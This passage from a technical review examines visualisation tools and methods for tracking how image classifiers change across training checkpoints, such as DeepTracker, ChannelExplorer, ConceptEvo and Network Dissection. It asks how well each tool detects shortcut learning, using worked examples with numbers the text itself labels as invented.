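A developer could turn only the misclassified daffodil's petals blue and run the new picture through both checkpoints. If the prediction at epoch 100 changed from "buttercup" to a blue species such as "bluebell", that would be good evidence that petal colour had caused the original mistake. If it stayed "buttercup", something else was probably responsible, such as the grass behind the flower.

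### Overfitting as a rival explanation

Training accuracy is more than 24 percentage points higher than validation accuracy, so the network had overfitted. The TFLearn script sets aside 10% of the 1,360 photographs, or 136, for validation. Getting 99 of these right matches the validation accuracy of 72.79%, which suggests that Zeng and colleagues used the same split. If so, the network misclassified about 34 of the 1,224 training photographs and 37 of the 136 validation photographs, and the daffodil may be just one of those 37.

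These numbers also rule out the simplest colour explanation, that the network labelled every yellow flower "buttercup". The training set would contain about 72 daffodils, and the network would have got all of them wrong, along with the dandelions and sunflowers. It made only 34 training errors in total, so it must have classified at least 38 of the daffodils correctly.

It could have done so by learning the daffodil's trumpet, a particular shade of yellow, or details of individual photographs. If it had memorised details of individual photographs, a new daffodil would match none of them, and the network would probably label it as a similar-looking class. Overfitting would then be the cause of the error, and colour would only explain why the network chose "buttercup" rather than "bluebell".

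If the daffodil came from the validation set, it was a new image from the same source as the training images. A shortcut should still work on such images, so the mistake looks more like overfitting. One error is not enough to tell, though, because even a good shortcut has exceptions. Counting which pairs of species the network confused would be more informative. If most of the 37 errors were between species of the same colour, colour would be a likely cause. If the network also confused yellow species with blue ones, the explanation would have to be broader.

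Reducing overfitting does not necessarily reduce the reliance on colour. Lengyel and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 on Flowers-102 with AugMix, a method that blends several altered copies of each training image. Accuracy on the original test images rose from 66.79% to 75.49%, but on the shifted images it rose only from 13.41% to 15.99%. The flower network may well have both overfitted and relied on colour.

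### Ninety epochs between two checkpoints

The case study cannot show when the network came to rely on yellow, if it did. The change could have happened at epoch 11 or epoch 99. It could also have happened before epoch 10, since Zeng and colleagues describe the early patches as abstract, and a plain piece of yellow petal might fit that description.

Keeping more checkpoints would have been easy. At the TFLearn script's batch size of 64, an epoch of 1,224 training photographs takes 20 updates. The script saves a checkpoint every 200 updates, or every ten epochs, but keeps only the latest. Changing the setting for how many it keeps would have left ten checkpoints from a 100-epoch run, and a developer could have tested them with a conflict set.

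Zeng and colleagues found the reliance on yellow in the later checkpoint, but their case study does not establish that the earlier checkpoint relied on shape and not on colour. Without that evidence, the case does not contradict the view that networks learn shortcuts first. If the network already relied on colour by epoch 10, the comparison would mainly show what it learned afterwards, which would fit the more detailed patches at epoch 100.

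At 20 updates per epoch, epoch 10 also came after only about 200 updates, roughly a quarter of one pass through CIFAR-10 with the same batch size. Even if colour became important only at epoch 20, that would still be early by the standards of larger datasets. The case therefore neither supports nor refutes the view that networks learn shortcuts first.

### Limits of the tool

Zeng and colleagues say scale remains a major problem because displaying all the weights causes severe visual clutter. In the layout above, the grid for the fifth layer has 98,304 cells with nine weights each. Zooming makes the cells legible but does not help the user choose which ones to look at. The locations of the changes also looked quite random to them, and they suggest adding filters based on domain knowledge.

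CNNComparator describes Euclidean distance as a simple measure and suggests trying others. Its developers evaluated it through their own case study on AlexNet. They expect the approach to extend easily to networks with similar convolutional layers, such as VGG and GoogLeNet, but comparing networks with different layouts would be much harder because there is no obvious way to pair their layers and channels.

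The CNNComparator paper also acknowledges that showing how a network changes over the whole run might be more natural than picking two epochs. It lists this as future work, along with comparisons between runs.

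## Later visual tools for following a network through training

CNNComparator compares two checkpoints, so its users cannot tell when a change between them happened. A layer also has too many weights to draw, and users can learn little from a weight about what a filter detects. Later tools addressed these problems by recording a whole run, letting users expand a network one level at a time, or comparing activations instead of weights.

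### Hundreds of moments from one run

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) note in *DeepTracker* that a developer who compares a few checkpoints has to choose the checkpoints, filters and images by hand. Their program covers the whole run. They built it with three experts and tested it on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Such a run takes about 1.2 million updates, and saving everything after each one would fill several petabytes. So they saved every 1,600 updates, for a total of about 750 saves and a terabyte of data.

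Each checkpoint holds the weights and gradients of the convolutional and fully connected layers, along with the network's predictions for all 50,000 validation images. It omits activations because storing them for every image would have taken far too much space.

The program groups classes whose error rates changed similarly and draws each group as a thin strip, with time running from left to right and colour showing the error rate. Users can open a group to see a strip for each class, then open a class to see a row for each of its 50 images, green where the network was right and red where it was wrong.

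DeepTracker also marks the moments when many images of a class change at once. For class c and save t, it counts

A(c, t) = number of images in c whose result was the same at the previous k saves and changes at t

The user chooses k. With k = 3, an image whose results are wrong, wrong, wrong, right adds one to the count at the fourth save, while an image with right, wrong, wrong, right adds nothing. A second count instead includes images whose results change and then stay the same. Liu and colleagues warn that the marks are sensitive to k and to the threshold for showing them.

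The network's classifications of nearly all the images in the class "mushroom" changed between two saves, and many other classes had similar jumps, although the experts had expected the error rate of each class to fall steadily. The network misclassified a few mushrooms throughout the run. The experts saw that these were white and orange, whereas the correctly classified ones were all red, and concluded that colour was a critical feature for this class.

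Nobody had to suspect colour beforehand, because the pictures the network kept getting wrong served as an accidental conflict set. The colour explanation is still uncertain, since white mushrooms may also differ from red ones in shape, and the experts did not recolour any pictures. DeepTracker also records only whether an answer was right. Two of the experts who gave feedback asked to see the wrong labels the network gave as well. Those would have helped here, because the colour explanation would be stronger if the network had mistaken the white mushrooms for other white objects.

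### Choosing which filters to show

To show how the weights change, DeepTracker starts with a diagram of the network and charts of statistics over time, such as the mean and spread of the weights in each block of layers. The user can open a block to see its layers, and a layer to see a row for each filter. Colour shows how much the filter changed since the previous save, measured, for example, by the cosine between its two versions.

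A ResNet-50 has about 26,500 filters, which is still too many to give each its own row. The program therefore picks out the filters that changed most at the moments it has marked for each class, for example the top 100 in the network. A grid with layers as rows and classes as columns shows where these filters are.

The three views are arranged as faces of a cube. The top shows classes over time, the front shows filters over time, and the side shows filters against classes. Neighbouring faces share an axis, so a user can start from a sudden change in one class, find the filters that changed at that moment, and then see which other classes are linked to the same filters.

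Some of these links involved backgrounds. One set of filters in the first layer was linked to many classes, and the experts found that many of the pictures had large areas of blue sky or ocean. A set in a deep layer was linked to three classes of objects in bushes, and another to mushrooms on grass and dogs on grass.

A link means only that the filters changed a lot when the results for the class jumped. With 26,500 filters and 1,000 classes, there are more than 26 million possible pairs, and some linked classes will look alike by chance. Liu and colleagues do not report how often randomly chosen groups of classes would also seem to have something in common.

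They tested some filters by setting their weights to zero. Two of the 64 filters in the first layer had not changed during the run, and switching them off made no difference. Switching off randomly chosen others in that layer added a few thousand errors on the validation images, so the test can detect filters that matter.

Two of the filters that the cube had singled out changed sharply while the network was unusually good at recognising gongs, but switching them off affected neither the accuracy for gongs nor the overall accuracy. Switching off the grass filters gave similar results. Liu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since a ResNet can lose several entire layers without much harm. Alternatively, the filters may have had little to do with gongs or grass. Liu and colleagues suggest switching off larger sets of linked filters from several layers together, which would help to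 decide between these explanations.

### From a family of models to a neuron

*iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) extends the idea of levels in both directions. Its top level is a tree of models that links each network to the modified versions a developer made from it. Double-clicking a model opens a diagram of its layers, and double-clicking a layer opens its neurons.

The neuron level shows only part of the layer. The program draws the largest weights, up to a number the user sets, and the neurons they connect. It also draws the neurons with the ten highest and ten lowest average activations. Colours show how strongly each neuron responds to the classes the user selected, and a separate panel lists the response of every neuron to every class.

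To help users decide where to look, iNNspector calculates statistics such as variance and skew for each set of weights or activations. It colours layers and whole models by these values, so an unusual distribution deep inside a network is visible from the top of the tree.

Unlike DeepTracker, iNNspector stores activations. Each checkpoint includes a sample of test images and the activations they produce in every layer. Spinner and colleagues trained 18 models on handwritten digits and saved 11 checkpoints of each, which took up about 70 GB, or 350 MB per checkpoint. That is a lot for such small images, and it shows why Liu and colleagues left activations out.

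Curves and histograms for each model show the changes during a run. The tree does not connect checkpoints from the same run. A model and its modified version come from separate runs, so their channels do not correspond.

Spinner and colleagues present three use cases, all of which concern the design of a network:

- A developer needs an image classifier for a device with little memory. The tree helps to compare the accuracy, speed and size of several versions. In the best one, the variance of the second layer grows during training while many values in the third stay near zero, so the developer changes the sizes of these layers.
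- A developer trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. These numbers should follow a standard normal distribution, which has a variance of 1. The variance is 2.02 in a version that gives this goal more weight and 12.38 in a version that gives more weight to accurate reconstruction.
- In another autoencoder, two layers have unusually skewed activations. The histogram contains only positive values, and the diagram of the layer shows why: the developer had accidentally added the function that replaces negative results with zero.

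The skew revealed the error because the error had distorted the distribution. A shortcut may not cause such a distortion. The activations of a channel that detects grass can have the same variance and skew as those of a channel that detects beaks, so a search for unusual distributions could easily miss the shortcut.

### Comparing channels by their responses

*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) compares how images activate a layer and does not use the weights. It reduces each channel to one number per image, so a layer with 512 channels describes each image with 512 numbers. By default, each number is the sum of the channel's activations above a threshold. These numbers don't show where in the image the channel responded, but the user can click on a channel to see its responses laid over the image.

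The program offers three views of every layer. One is a scatterplot with one point per image, which places images with similar numbers close together. Reducing hundreds of numbers to two dimensions distorts the distances, so the program also finds clusters in the original numbers and outlines them.

A second view shows how many strongly active channels two images have in common. For each image i, the program takes the set Sᵢ of its most active channels and calculates the Jaccard similarity:

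J = |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ|

If channels 1, 2 and 5 are the most active for one picture and channels 2, 5 and 9 for another, the pictures share two of the four channels, so J is 0.5.

The remaining view is a grid with a row for each channel and a column for each image, grouped by class. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues call it a heat map, although it does not mark regions of an image. A channel that responds to all the sharks and nothing else forms a dark stripe across the shark columns. The program sorts the rows to put the channels that best separate the classes first.

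In a late layer of InceptionV3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, photographs of bison formed two clusters, one with cold surroundings and one with hot ones. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues used the clusters to split the class in two, but the example is also relevant to finding background shortcuts. The clusters are evidence that a late layer still encodes the surroundings, or perhaps the animal's winter coat, but not that the network relies on either to recognise a bison.

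Clusters can have other causes too. Among 50 photographs labelled "tiger cat", one of the two clusters consisted of mislabelled tigers. The plot looks much the same in both cases, so someone has to look at the photographs to find the cause.

ChannelExplorer shows one trained network at a time, but a developer could compare two checkpoints by opening each in its own copy of the program. Comparing the two grids row by row works only if channels keep their roles between checkpoints, though the Jaccard values don't depend on this. The scatterplots need particular care because their layout depends heavily on a random starting arrangement and can differ even for the same checkpoint.

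### Matching groups of images

*TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two sets of activations for the same inputs. The sets can come from two networks, two layers or two points in training.

For each set, the program builds what topologists call a mapper graph. It sorts the inputs by a number, usually the length of the activation vector, and divides the range into, for example, 50 overlapping intervals. Within each interval, it clusters inputs with similar activations. Each cluster becomes a node, and the program connects nodes that share inputs, which is possible because the intervals overlap.

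The program then matches the nodes of the two graphs by their inputs. The strength of a match, w, is again the Jaccard similarity, this time between the sets of inputs in two nodes. To draw the graphs side by side with matching nodes in similar places, the program minimises

E = E₁ + E₂ + λ Σ wᵢⱼ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²

Here E₁ and E₂ keep each graph readable, and pᵢ and pⱼ are the positions of two matched nodes. At λ = 0 the program lays out each graph independently. Higher values of λ pull matched nodes closer together.

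Finally, the program divides the combined graph into regions and labels each by what happened to its groups. A group may have stayed together, split, merged with others, taken part in a more complicated exchange, or appeared in only one of the graphs. The user can open a region to see the connections between smaller groups, and then the inputs.

As with CKA, the order of the channels does not matter, but TopoAlign can also show which inputs changed groups.

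Yan and colleagues tested this too, but with a language model. They fine-tuned BERT to identify the role of prepositions and similar words in a sentence, then compared the model at epochs 2 and 6. At epoch 2, one group of examples mixed two uses of the word "like", and the model classified 64.5% of the group correctly. By epoch 6, the two uses had separated and accuracy was 100%.

Their only example with images compares CLIP's picture encoder with its caption encoder. The picture encoder grouped women standing next to fire hydrants with other women, while the caption encoder grouped them with fire hydrants. Two checkpoints of an image classifier could differ in the same way. An early one might group waterbirds on land with landbirds, and a later one with other waterbirds.

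The result depends partly on the settings. With the defaults, the program divided one group from epoch 2 among seven regions. When Yan and colleagues gave more weight to connections within the epoch 2 graph, the program kept the group in a single region. The same change can therefore look like several separate matches or like one group splitting up.

TopoAlign compares only two sets at a time, but Yan and colleagues plan to extend it to sequences of checkpoints. One participant in their study suggested using it to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, to find out why its accuracy had dropped on some categories. The method already allows this, with the pretrained weights as the earlier checkpoint.

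### An illustration: birds on water

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a developer suspects a bird classifier of using the background. The developer has 200 validation pictures, 50 for each combination of bird and background, and enters the four combinations into DeepTracker as separate classes. The program's usual interval of 1,600 updates between saves would be much too long, because it is 21 epochs on the Waterbirds training set with batches of 64. The developer therefore saves more often at the start.

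| Correct answers after | 0 updates | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water (50) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 45 | 47 | 49 |
| Waterbirds on land (50) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 31 |
| Landbirds on land (50) | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Landbirds on water (50) | 50 | 49 | 48 | 8 | 9 | 37 |
| All pictures (200) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 106 | 112 | 167 |

For the first 20 updates, the network labels almost everything "landbird". Between updates 20 and 40, its labels for at least 43 waterbirds on water change from wrong to right, and its labels for at least 40 landbirds on water change from right to wrong. Overall accuracy rises only from 50% to 53%, so an ordinary accuracy curve would barely show these changes, but DeepTracker with k = 2 would mark them in both groups. The two groups have only the water in common, so their opposite jumps are good evidence that the network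 has begun to follow the background. By update 1,000, the network also recognises many of the birds.

The developer now knows which checkpoints to compare, but finding the filters related to water is harder. DeepTracker can list the filters that changed most between updates 20 and 40. However, Liu and colleagues found that filters change most at the beginning of a run, so the list would probably include many unrelated to water.

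ChannelExplorer could shorten the search for channels that carry the background cue. The developer loads the checkpoint from update 40, enters the four combinations of bird and background as groups, and looks for channels with stripes across both groups on water. If landbirds on water in one late layer have an average Jaccard similarity of, say, 0.6 with waterbirds on water and 0.3 with landbirds on land, that layer groups the pictures mainly by background. If switching off the striped channels restores the correct answers for landbirds on water, while switching off the same number of random channels does not, the developer has probably found channels that carry the cue.

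### Testing the tools with users

None of the papers on these four tools includes an experiment in which users had to find a planted shortcut by comparing checkpoints.

| Tool | Checkpoints compared | Levels | What it compares | Shortcut as a test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTracker | Hundreds from one run | Network, layer, filter; class, image | Weights, right and wrong predictions | No, but experts noticed colour and background cues |
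| iNNspector | 11 per model in the examples | Family of models, model, layer, neuron | Weights, activations, accuracy and loss | No |
| ChannelExplorer | One | Layer, channel, image | Activations | No |
| TopoAlign | Two | Whole layer, group of inputs, single input | Activations | No |

Most evaluations measured people's opinions of the tools. DeepTracker's main users were the three experts who had helped design it. Liu and colleagues also presented it to about 20 people at a workshop and let 12 other experts try it. The reactions were favourable, but nobody measured whether the experts found more problems using DeepTracker than without it.

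Spinner and colleagues set their use cases as tasks for four participants, two of whom had already taken part in the interviews that shaped the design. All four completed the first two tasks in 22 to 40 minutes, with help from the researchers when they asked for it. They rated the work as easier than with their usual tools, but did not repeat it with those tools for comparison. Three wanted a confusion matrix, a table showing which classes the network mistakes for which, and Spinner and colleagues added one after the study. This would be one of the most useful views for investigating a shortcut.

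Five researchers, none of whom knew mapper graphs, evaluated TopoAlign. After a 15-minute tutorial, they explored the program for half an hour and gave their opinions. They found the matching of regions helpful, but one at first misread the positions of the nodes as distances between clusters.

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues tested ChannelExplorer with nine participants. They describe them as expert users, but all nine were graduate students who had taken a course in deep learning, and three came from fields other than computer science. The participants worked with 25 pictures of two kinds of shark, two kinds of cat and a wild dog. All nine agreed that the network confused the two kinds of shark most.

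Participants agreed much less about where in the network the problem lay. When asked to trace a confusing picture back to the layer where the confusion became less noticeable, they gave answers that varied widely across the later part of the network. They also picked out channels that seemed to respond to the wrong things, but removing all of these channels did not change the network's performance. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues conclude that the program can point to a range of possible regions but not to an exact layer or channel. Even this conclusion may be too strong, because nobody had planted a fault in a known place, so the study could not show whether the range included the right region.

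Researchers could solve this problem by training some networks with a planted cue, like the pink square that Kondapaneni and colleagues added to pictures of eiders, and others without one. They could then give one group of participants the visual tool and another group only the accuracy curves and the misclassified pictures. Both groups would be asked whether each network uses a shortcut, what the cue is and when the network began to use it. A conflict set would provide the correct answer to the last question. The networks without a cue would be essential, because people who expect a shortcut may well see one in a few suggestive pictures of grass.

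## Tracking what neurons and image regions stand for

Participants in the ChannelExplorer study picked out channels that seemed to respond to the wrong things. These judgements depend on the third premise of the argument for comparing checkpoints, which is that a measured change inside the network can be read as a change in what the network detects. Papers that track such changes usually call a whole channel a "neuron", and many represent its response to each image with a single number, the highest value in its activation map.

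### What the strongest patches leave open

The simplest way to find out what a channel detects is to look at the image patches that activate it most. CNNComparator takes these patches from a single picture, but even patches from many pictures can be ambiguous. If nine patches all show yellow petals, the channel may detect yellow, petals or only the combination. A developer can tell these cases apart by comparing the channel's activations on photographs of a yellow flower and a yellow car, and on copies with the petals and paint changed to blue. The activations below are invented.

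| What the channel detects | Yellow petals | Same petals in blue | Yellow car | Same car in blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Petals | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow petals only | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If most petals in the image collection are yellow and few other things are yellow, all three channels could have the same nine strongest patches. What a channel detects could also change from the first row to the third between epochs 10 and 100 without any change in its strongest patches.

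A visible change in the patches can be ambiguous too. In *An Empirical Study of Feature Dynamics During Fine-tuning*, Behzadi-Khormouji, De Roeck and Oramas adapted three pretrained networks to new datasets. After successive epochs, they averaged the patches from each class that activated each filter most strongly. One dataset showed fruit and vegetables on a plain white background. Some filters that had responded to the object began to respond to its border with the background as well, and heat maps of a ResNet50 filter moved from an onion towards the background. Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues attribute this to the white background. But the border between an onion and a white background is also the onion's outline, so these filters may have learned something about shape. Testing them on photographs of onions on a dark table would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a filter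 that depends on white would stop responding.

### ConceptEvo: one map for all checkpoints

Nobody can look through the patches of thousands of channels at every checkpoint. ConceptEvo, a method that Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, introduced, instead gives every channel a position in a shared space, where channels that detect similar things should be close together. It works in four steps:

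1. Take a fully trained network as the reference and list the ten images that activate each of its channels most.
2. Give each channel a vector of 30 numbers, and adjust these vectors until channels with top images in common have similar ones.
3. Give each image a vector too, chosen so that the average over a channel's top images is close to that channel's vector.
4. For any other checkpoint, list each channel's top images and average their vectors.

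In the second step, the loss for two channels n and m that share a top image is

−log σ(vₙ · vₘ) − Σᵣ [log(1 − σ(vₙ · vᵣ)) + log(1 − σ(vₘ · vᵣ))]

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and r runs over three randomly chosen channels. The first term pulls the pair together, and the others push both away from the random channels.

A new checkpoint requires repeating only the fourth step. Suppose vectors had two numbers instead of 30, with pictures of yellow flowers near (4, 0) and pictures of yellow cars near (0, 4). If a channel's top ten images at epoch 10 are five of each, the channel is near (2, 2). If all ten are flowers at epoch 100, it has moved close to (4, 0), and a developer can read this path as a change from yellow things to yellow flowers. One real InceptionV3 channel went from dark backgrounds to circles with a dark eye, and then to heads with a dark eye.

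The vectors describe whole images, although a channel may respond to only a small part of each. Park and colleagues argue that unrelated content, such as the background, varies randomly between a channel's top images and so cancels out in the average. But spuriously correlated content does not vary randomly. If all the cows in a dataset stand on grass, a cow detector and a grass detector may have the same ten top images, and therefore the same position. A channel could then switch from detecting cows to detecting grass without any change in its position.

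ConceptEvo also scores how important a channel's change is for a class. For each image of the class, it multiplies the change in the channel's activations by the gradient of the class score at the earlier checkpoint:

S(x) = gradient of the class score · (later activations − earlier activations)

If the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation and the activation grows by 2, S is 1. The importance is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. The size of S doesn't affect it, so a channel with a tiny positive S for every image gets the highest possible importance.

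For the class "bow tie" in VGG16, a channel that changed from detecting orange circles to detecting hands scored 0.92. Other important channels came to detect necks and faces. This surprised the researchers, who then found that over 70% of the bow tie pictures show a person wearing one. The score therefore points to a possible shortcut that nobody had deliberately introduced. A network that looks for a neck might miss a bow tie in a shop window, but the paper doesn't test this.

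### What the tests of ConceptEvo measure

In an online evaluation, 260 participants each saw sets of six channels, with nine patches representing each channel. Five of the channels were close together in ConceptEvo's space or had been matched by hand, and the sixth was random. Participants selected the channels that seemed to belong together. The AUC was 0.90 for channels from the reference network and 0.86 for channels from different networks and epochs.

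Participants also briefly described in writing what the channels had in common. Descriptions of the same group had an average similarity in meaning of 0.40 when the channels came from different epochs of one network, compared with 0.455 for groups matched by hand and 0.28 for all pairs of descriptions. People therefore recognise the groups fairly reliably. But they saw only the strongest patches, so they would also have agreed about the yellow petals.

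In a second test, the researchers ranked each layer's channels by importance score for 100 ImageNet classes and split them into quarters. They then replaced the later checkpoint's activations with those from an earlier checkpoint, one quarter at a time, and measured accuracy. Accuracy dropped most when they reverted the most important quarter. Reverting a random quarter lowered accuracy less than reverting the second most important one, and reverting the least important sometimes raised it. The scores therefore contain information about the predictions, but the test does not check whether a label such as "hand" correctly describes a channel.

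Park and colleagues also report a link between slow concept change and overfitting. They made a VGG16 overfit by removing dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. They did the same to a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, by removing weight decay. The VGG16 reached 99% accuracy on the training images but 37% on the test images. The table shows the average distance the channels moved, in units of 0.0001, while training accuracy rose.

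| Network | Training accuracy | Well trained | Overfitted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | About 25% to 50% | 2.08 | 1.94 | −7% |
| VGG16 | About 50% to 75% | 2.90 | 1.76 | −39% |
| ConvNeXt | About 25% to 50% | 1.49 | 1.48 | −1% |
| ConvNeXt | About 50% to 75% | 1.33 | 1.27 | −5% |

Only one of the four differences is large. Training accuracy also rose quickly in the overfitted networks, so their channels may have moved less because they had fewer updates. Overfitting is also not the same as shortcut learning, and nobody has shown that channels move differently when a network learns a shortcut.

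When a VGG16 was trained with too high a learning rate, which makes each update too large, almost all the channels in its last convolutional layer came to respond mainly to backgrounds. This is the paper's clearest warning sign, but it indicates failed training rather than a background shortcut, because accuracy also collapsed.

### I2X: from heat maps to prototypes

ConceptEvo tracks channels. *Why Does It Look There?* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents I2X, which tracks image regions and relates them to the network's confidence.

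I2X starts from the finished network. For each image, the last convolutional layer outputs a small grid with a list of activations at each position. I2X collects these lists from many training images and sorts them into 32 clusters for handwritten digits or 128 for CIFAR-10. Each cluster is a "prototype", a recurring pattern such as the corner of a 7, and every grid position belongs to one prototype.

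The method then returns to the earlier checkpoints and makes a heat map of each image with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each position contributed to the predicted class. The strength of a prototype in an image is the average heat over its positions. In an invented example with four positions, the first two belong to prototype A and the others to prototype B:

| | Position 1 (A) | Position 2 (A) | Position 3 (B) | Position 4 (B) | Strength of A | Strength of B |
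|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Between these checkpoints, A lost 0.4 and B gained 0.4. I2X groups images whose class probabilities changed in similar ways, then averages the changes in probability and the increases in prototype strength within each group. It ignores decreases and very small increases, so only B would count here. Finally, it fits a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients:

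change in confidence ≈ β × increase in prototype strength

A large positive β for a prototype and the class "7" means that confidence in "7" tended to rise when the heat on that prototype increased. This is a correlation, and Li and colleagues say they do not aim to establish causes.

A ResNet-50 trained on handwritten digits, and analysed with I2X every 40 updates, learned to tell 7 from the other digits in stages. It first separated 7 from 6, which lacks the horizontal stroke at the top and the diagonal below it, and from 2, which seldom has the corner at the centre right. It separated 7 from 1 and 9 later, because they share several prototypes with 7.

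In CIFAR-10, the prototype that caused the most confusion was an edge between black and orange, which appears on both cats and dogs. The researchers trained for one more epoch without the cats and dogs that have this edge, then for one epoch on the full set, and counted 238.60 confusions between the two animals. Training for two epochs on the full set instead gave 261.20. These are averages over five repeats with standard deviations of 21.90 and 30.77, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On digits, one epoch without a confusing prototype reduced the confusions between 2 and 7 from 14.80 to 9.80.

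I2X calls such prototypes uncertain because they support one class at some checkpoints and another class at others. But a shortcut predicts the label in almost every training image, so it should support the same class throughout training, and a developer should examine the steady prototypes at least as closely as the uncertain ones. Because the prototypes come from the finished network, a cue that the network used early and then dropped may have no prototype. A heat map also cannot separate properties that occupy the same pixels. On a tinted digit, the heat falls on the stroke whether the network uses the stroke's colour or its shape.

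### When a second run learns another way

Li and colleagues also retrained the digit network from scratch. In the first run, the network began to separate 7 from 2 by the corner at the centre right. In the second, it began with a dot at the upper centre and later relied on a prototype that both digits share. The second network mistook more 7s for 2s.

The I2X paper attributes the difference to the random order of the training images. Two runs are little evidence for this, and the paper does not say whether both started from the same weights. Each run's prototypes also come from its own finished network, so some of the difference may come from how the clustering divided the strokes. The general point is still plausible, since core-only accuracy also varied greatly between runs when Murali and colleagues combined digits with patched Japanese characters.

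For a developer diagnosing a network already in use, that network's own run is the right one to study, even if another run might have gone differently. A claim about the dataset or the design, such as "networks trained on these flowers learn yellow first", needs several runs. If only half of all runs learned yellow first, a single run would show that order half the time, while five runs would all show it about 3% of the time (1 in 32). The developer cannot match channels across these runs by number, but can compare the runs by their accuracy on a conflict set or by the names of what their channels detect.

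### Names from labelled pictures

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced human judgement of patches with a measurement. They assembled a set of images called Broden, in which labels mark the pixels of objects, parts, materials and colours, while textures and scenes have labels for the whole image. For each channel, they highlight the positions where its activation is in the top 0.5% and compare them with the pixels of every concept:

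IoU = overlap between highlighted area and concept ÷ total area covered by either

A channel is named as a detector for the concept with which it has the highest IoU, provided that IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low. If the highlighted area and the yellow pixels each cover 100 units and 8 of these overlap, IoU is 8/192, or 0.042, and the channel counts as a yellow detector although 92% of its highlighted area is not yellow. The rule can also miss a channel that highlights only one colour. Since the highlighted area is only about 0.5% of the total, the channel's IoU cannot reach 0.04 if that colour covers more than 12.5% of all pixels. The absence of a detector for a common colour therefore does not rule out that colour as a shortcut.

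Human raters and the algorithm sometimes named the same channel differently. Raters called one channel a "windows" detector, while the algorithm labelled it "chequered", which is the same problem as in the yellow petal example. The longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that raters accepted 75% of the algorithm's names for object detectors in the fifth layer of an AlexNet, but only 39% of its names for texture detectors.

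Both versions follow an AlexNet as it learns to classify scenes. Object and part detectors began to appear in the fifth layer after about 10,000 updates, a little over one epoch. Bau and colleagues found no sign that channels became texture detectors before becoming object detectors. But some channels did change what they detected. Two detected roads at first, and later one detected cars and the other aeroplanes. These channels may have moved from the surroundings to the object, whereas a developer would worry about a move from the object to the surroundings.

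Fine-tuning changed the names of more channels. When the researchers adapted an AlexNet from recognising objects to recognising scenes, 139 of the 256 channels in the fifth layer kept the same name. Most of the other 117 were renamed for something similar in shape, texture or colour. One channel's name changed from white dogs to waterfalls, with "white" and "crystalline" in between. That channel may have responded to rough white surfaces throughout, with only the best available name changing.

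### Names from a caption model

Labelling pixels takes a lot of work. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, avoid it with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. A channel gets the word whose scores across a set of images best match its activations. To draw its path through training, Concept-Monitor places the channel at a weighted average of the words' positions in CLIP's text space:

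weight of word i = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the match with word i and T is a setting. If the only words are "yellow" and "petal", and a channel matches them at 0.05 and 0.04, T = 0.01 gives weights of 73% and 27%, while T = 0.5 gives almost exactly half each. The distances on the map therefore depend on T as well as on the channel.

Users can mark any word on the map, even an unwanted one such as "grass", and see which channels move toward it. This would be well suited to finding shortcuts, but Khan and colleagues did not test it on a known shortcut.

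Concept-Monitor found that channels in the last block of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes began with lines and textures and moved on to objects and scenes. This seems to contradict Network Dissection. The naming method is probably not the reason, since Concept-Monitor gave consistent results when it used Network Dissection's scores. The timing may explain it, because Concept-Monitor's first checkpoint came after about 1,400 updates, long before object detectors appeared in Network Dissection's AlexNet. The networks also differ, and ResNets include batch normalisation, which Bau and colleagues suspect makes it easier for concepts to move between channels during training.

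Khan and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another on images with small changes designed to fool it. The two networks had similar concepts at first but diverged after epoch 5. At the end of training, the normally trained network had 2 colour detectors in its last block, and the other had 30. A developer could use a count like this to see when a network starts to move away from colour, though it doesn't show how much the remaining detectors matter.

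A pruning experiment by Khan and colleagues shows why such counts need a baseline. They repeatedly trained a network, set 40% of its weights to zero and returned the rest to their random starting values. The number of channels that matched a recognisable concept, often a simple one such as a colour, rose even though every remaining weight was random. They believe the choice of which weights to remove carries information from training. A channel can be labelled a colour detector without any trained weights, so the developer should also count colour detectors at the untrained checkpoint.

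Naming channels also allows comparisons between networks whose channels do not correspond. In *CAN* (Concept-Aligned Neurons), Li, Jeong and colleagues (2024) present a program that names the channels of two networks with CLIP, arranges the names from general to specific, and shows how many channels each network has for each concept. They compared a ResNet-50 trained on artificial objects with one trained on natural objects. Among the channels for underwater scenes, the first network had detectors for snorkels and oxygen masks, and the second had detectors for anemone fish and sea slugs.

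Channels with the same name can respond to different things in different networks. In the network trained on artificial objects, the program's "sled dog" channels responded to sleds and to dogs pulling them. In the other network, they responded to huskies and similar dogs, mostly in residential areas. A developer who compared only the names would have concluded that both networks detect the same thing. The case studies in *CAN* do not compare checkpoints of one run, but the program could do so because it accepts any two sets of channels.

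### Channels that respond to several things

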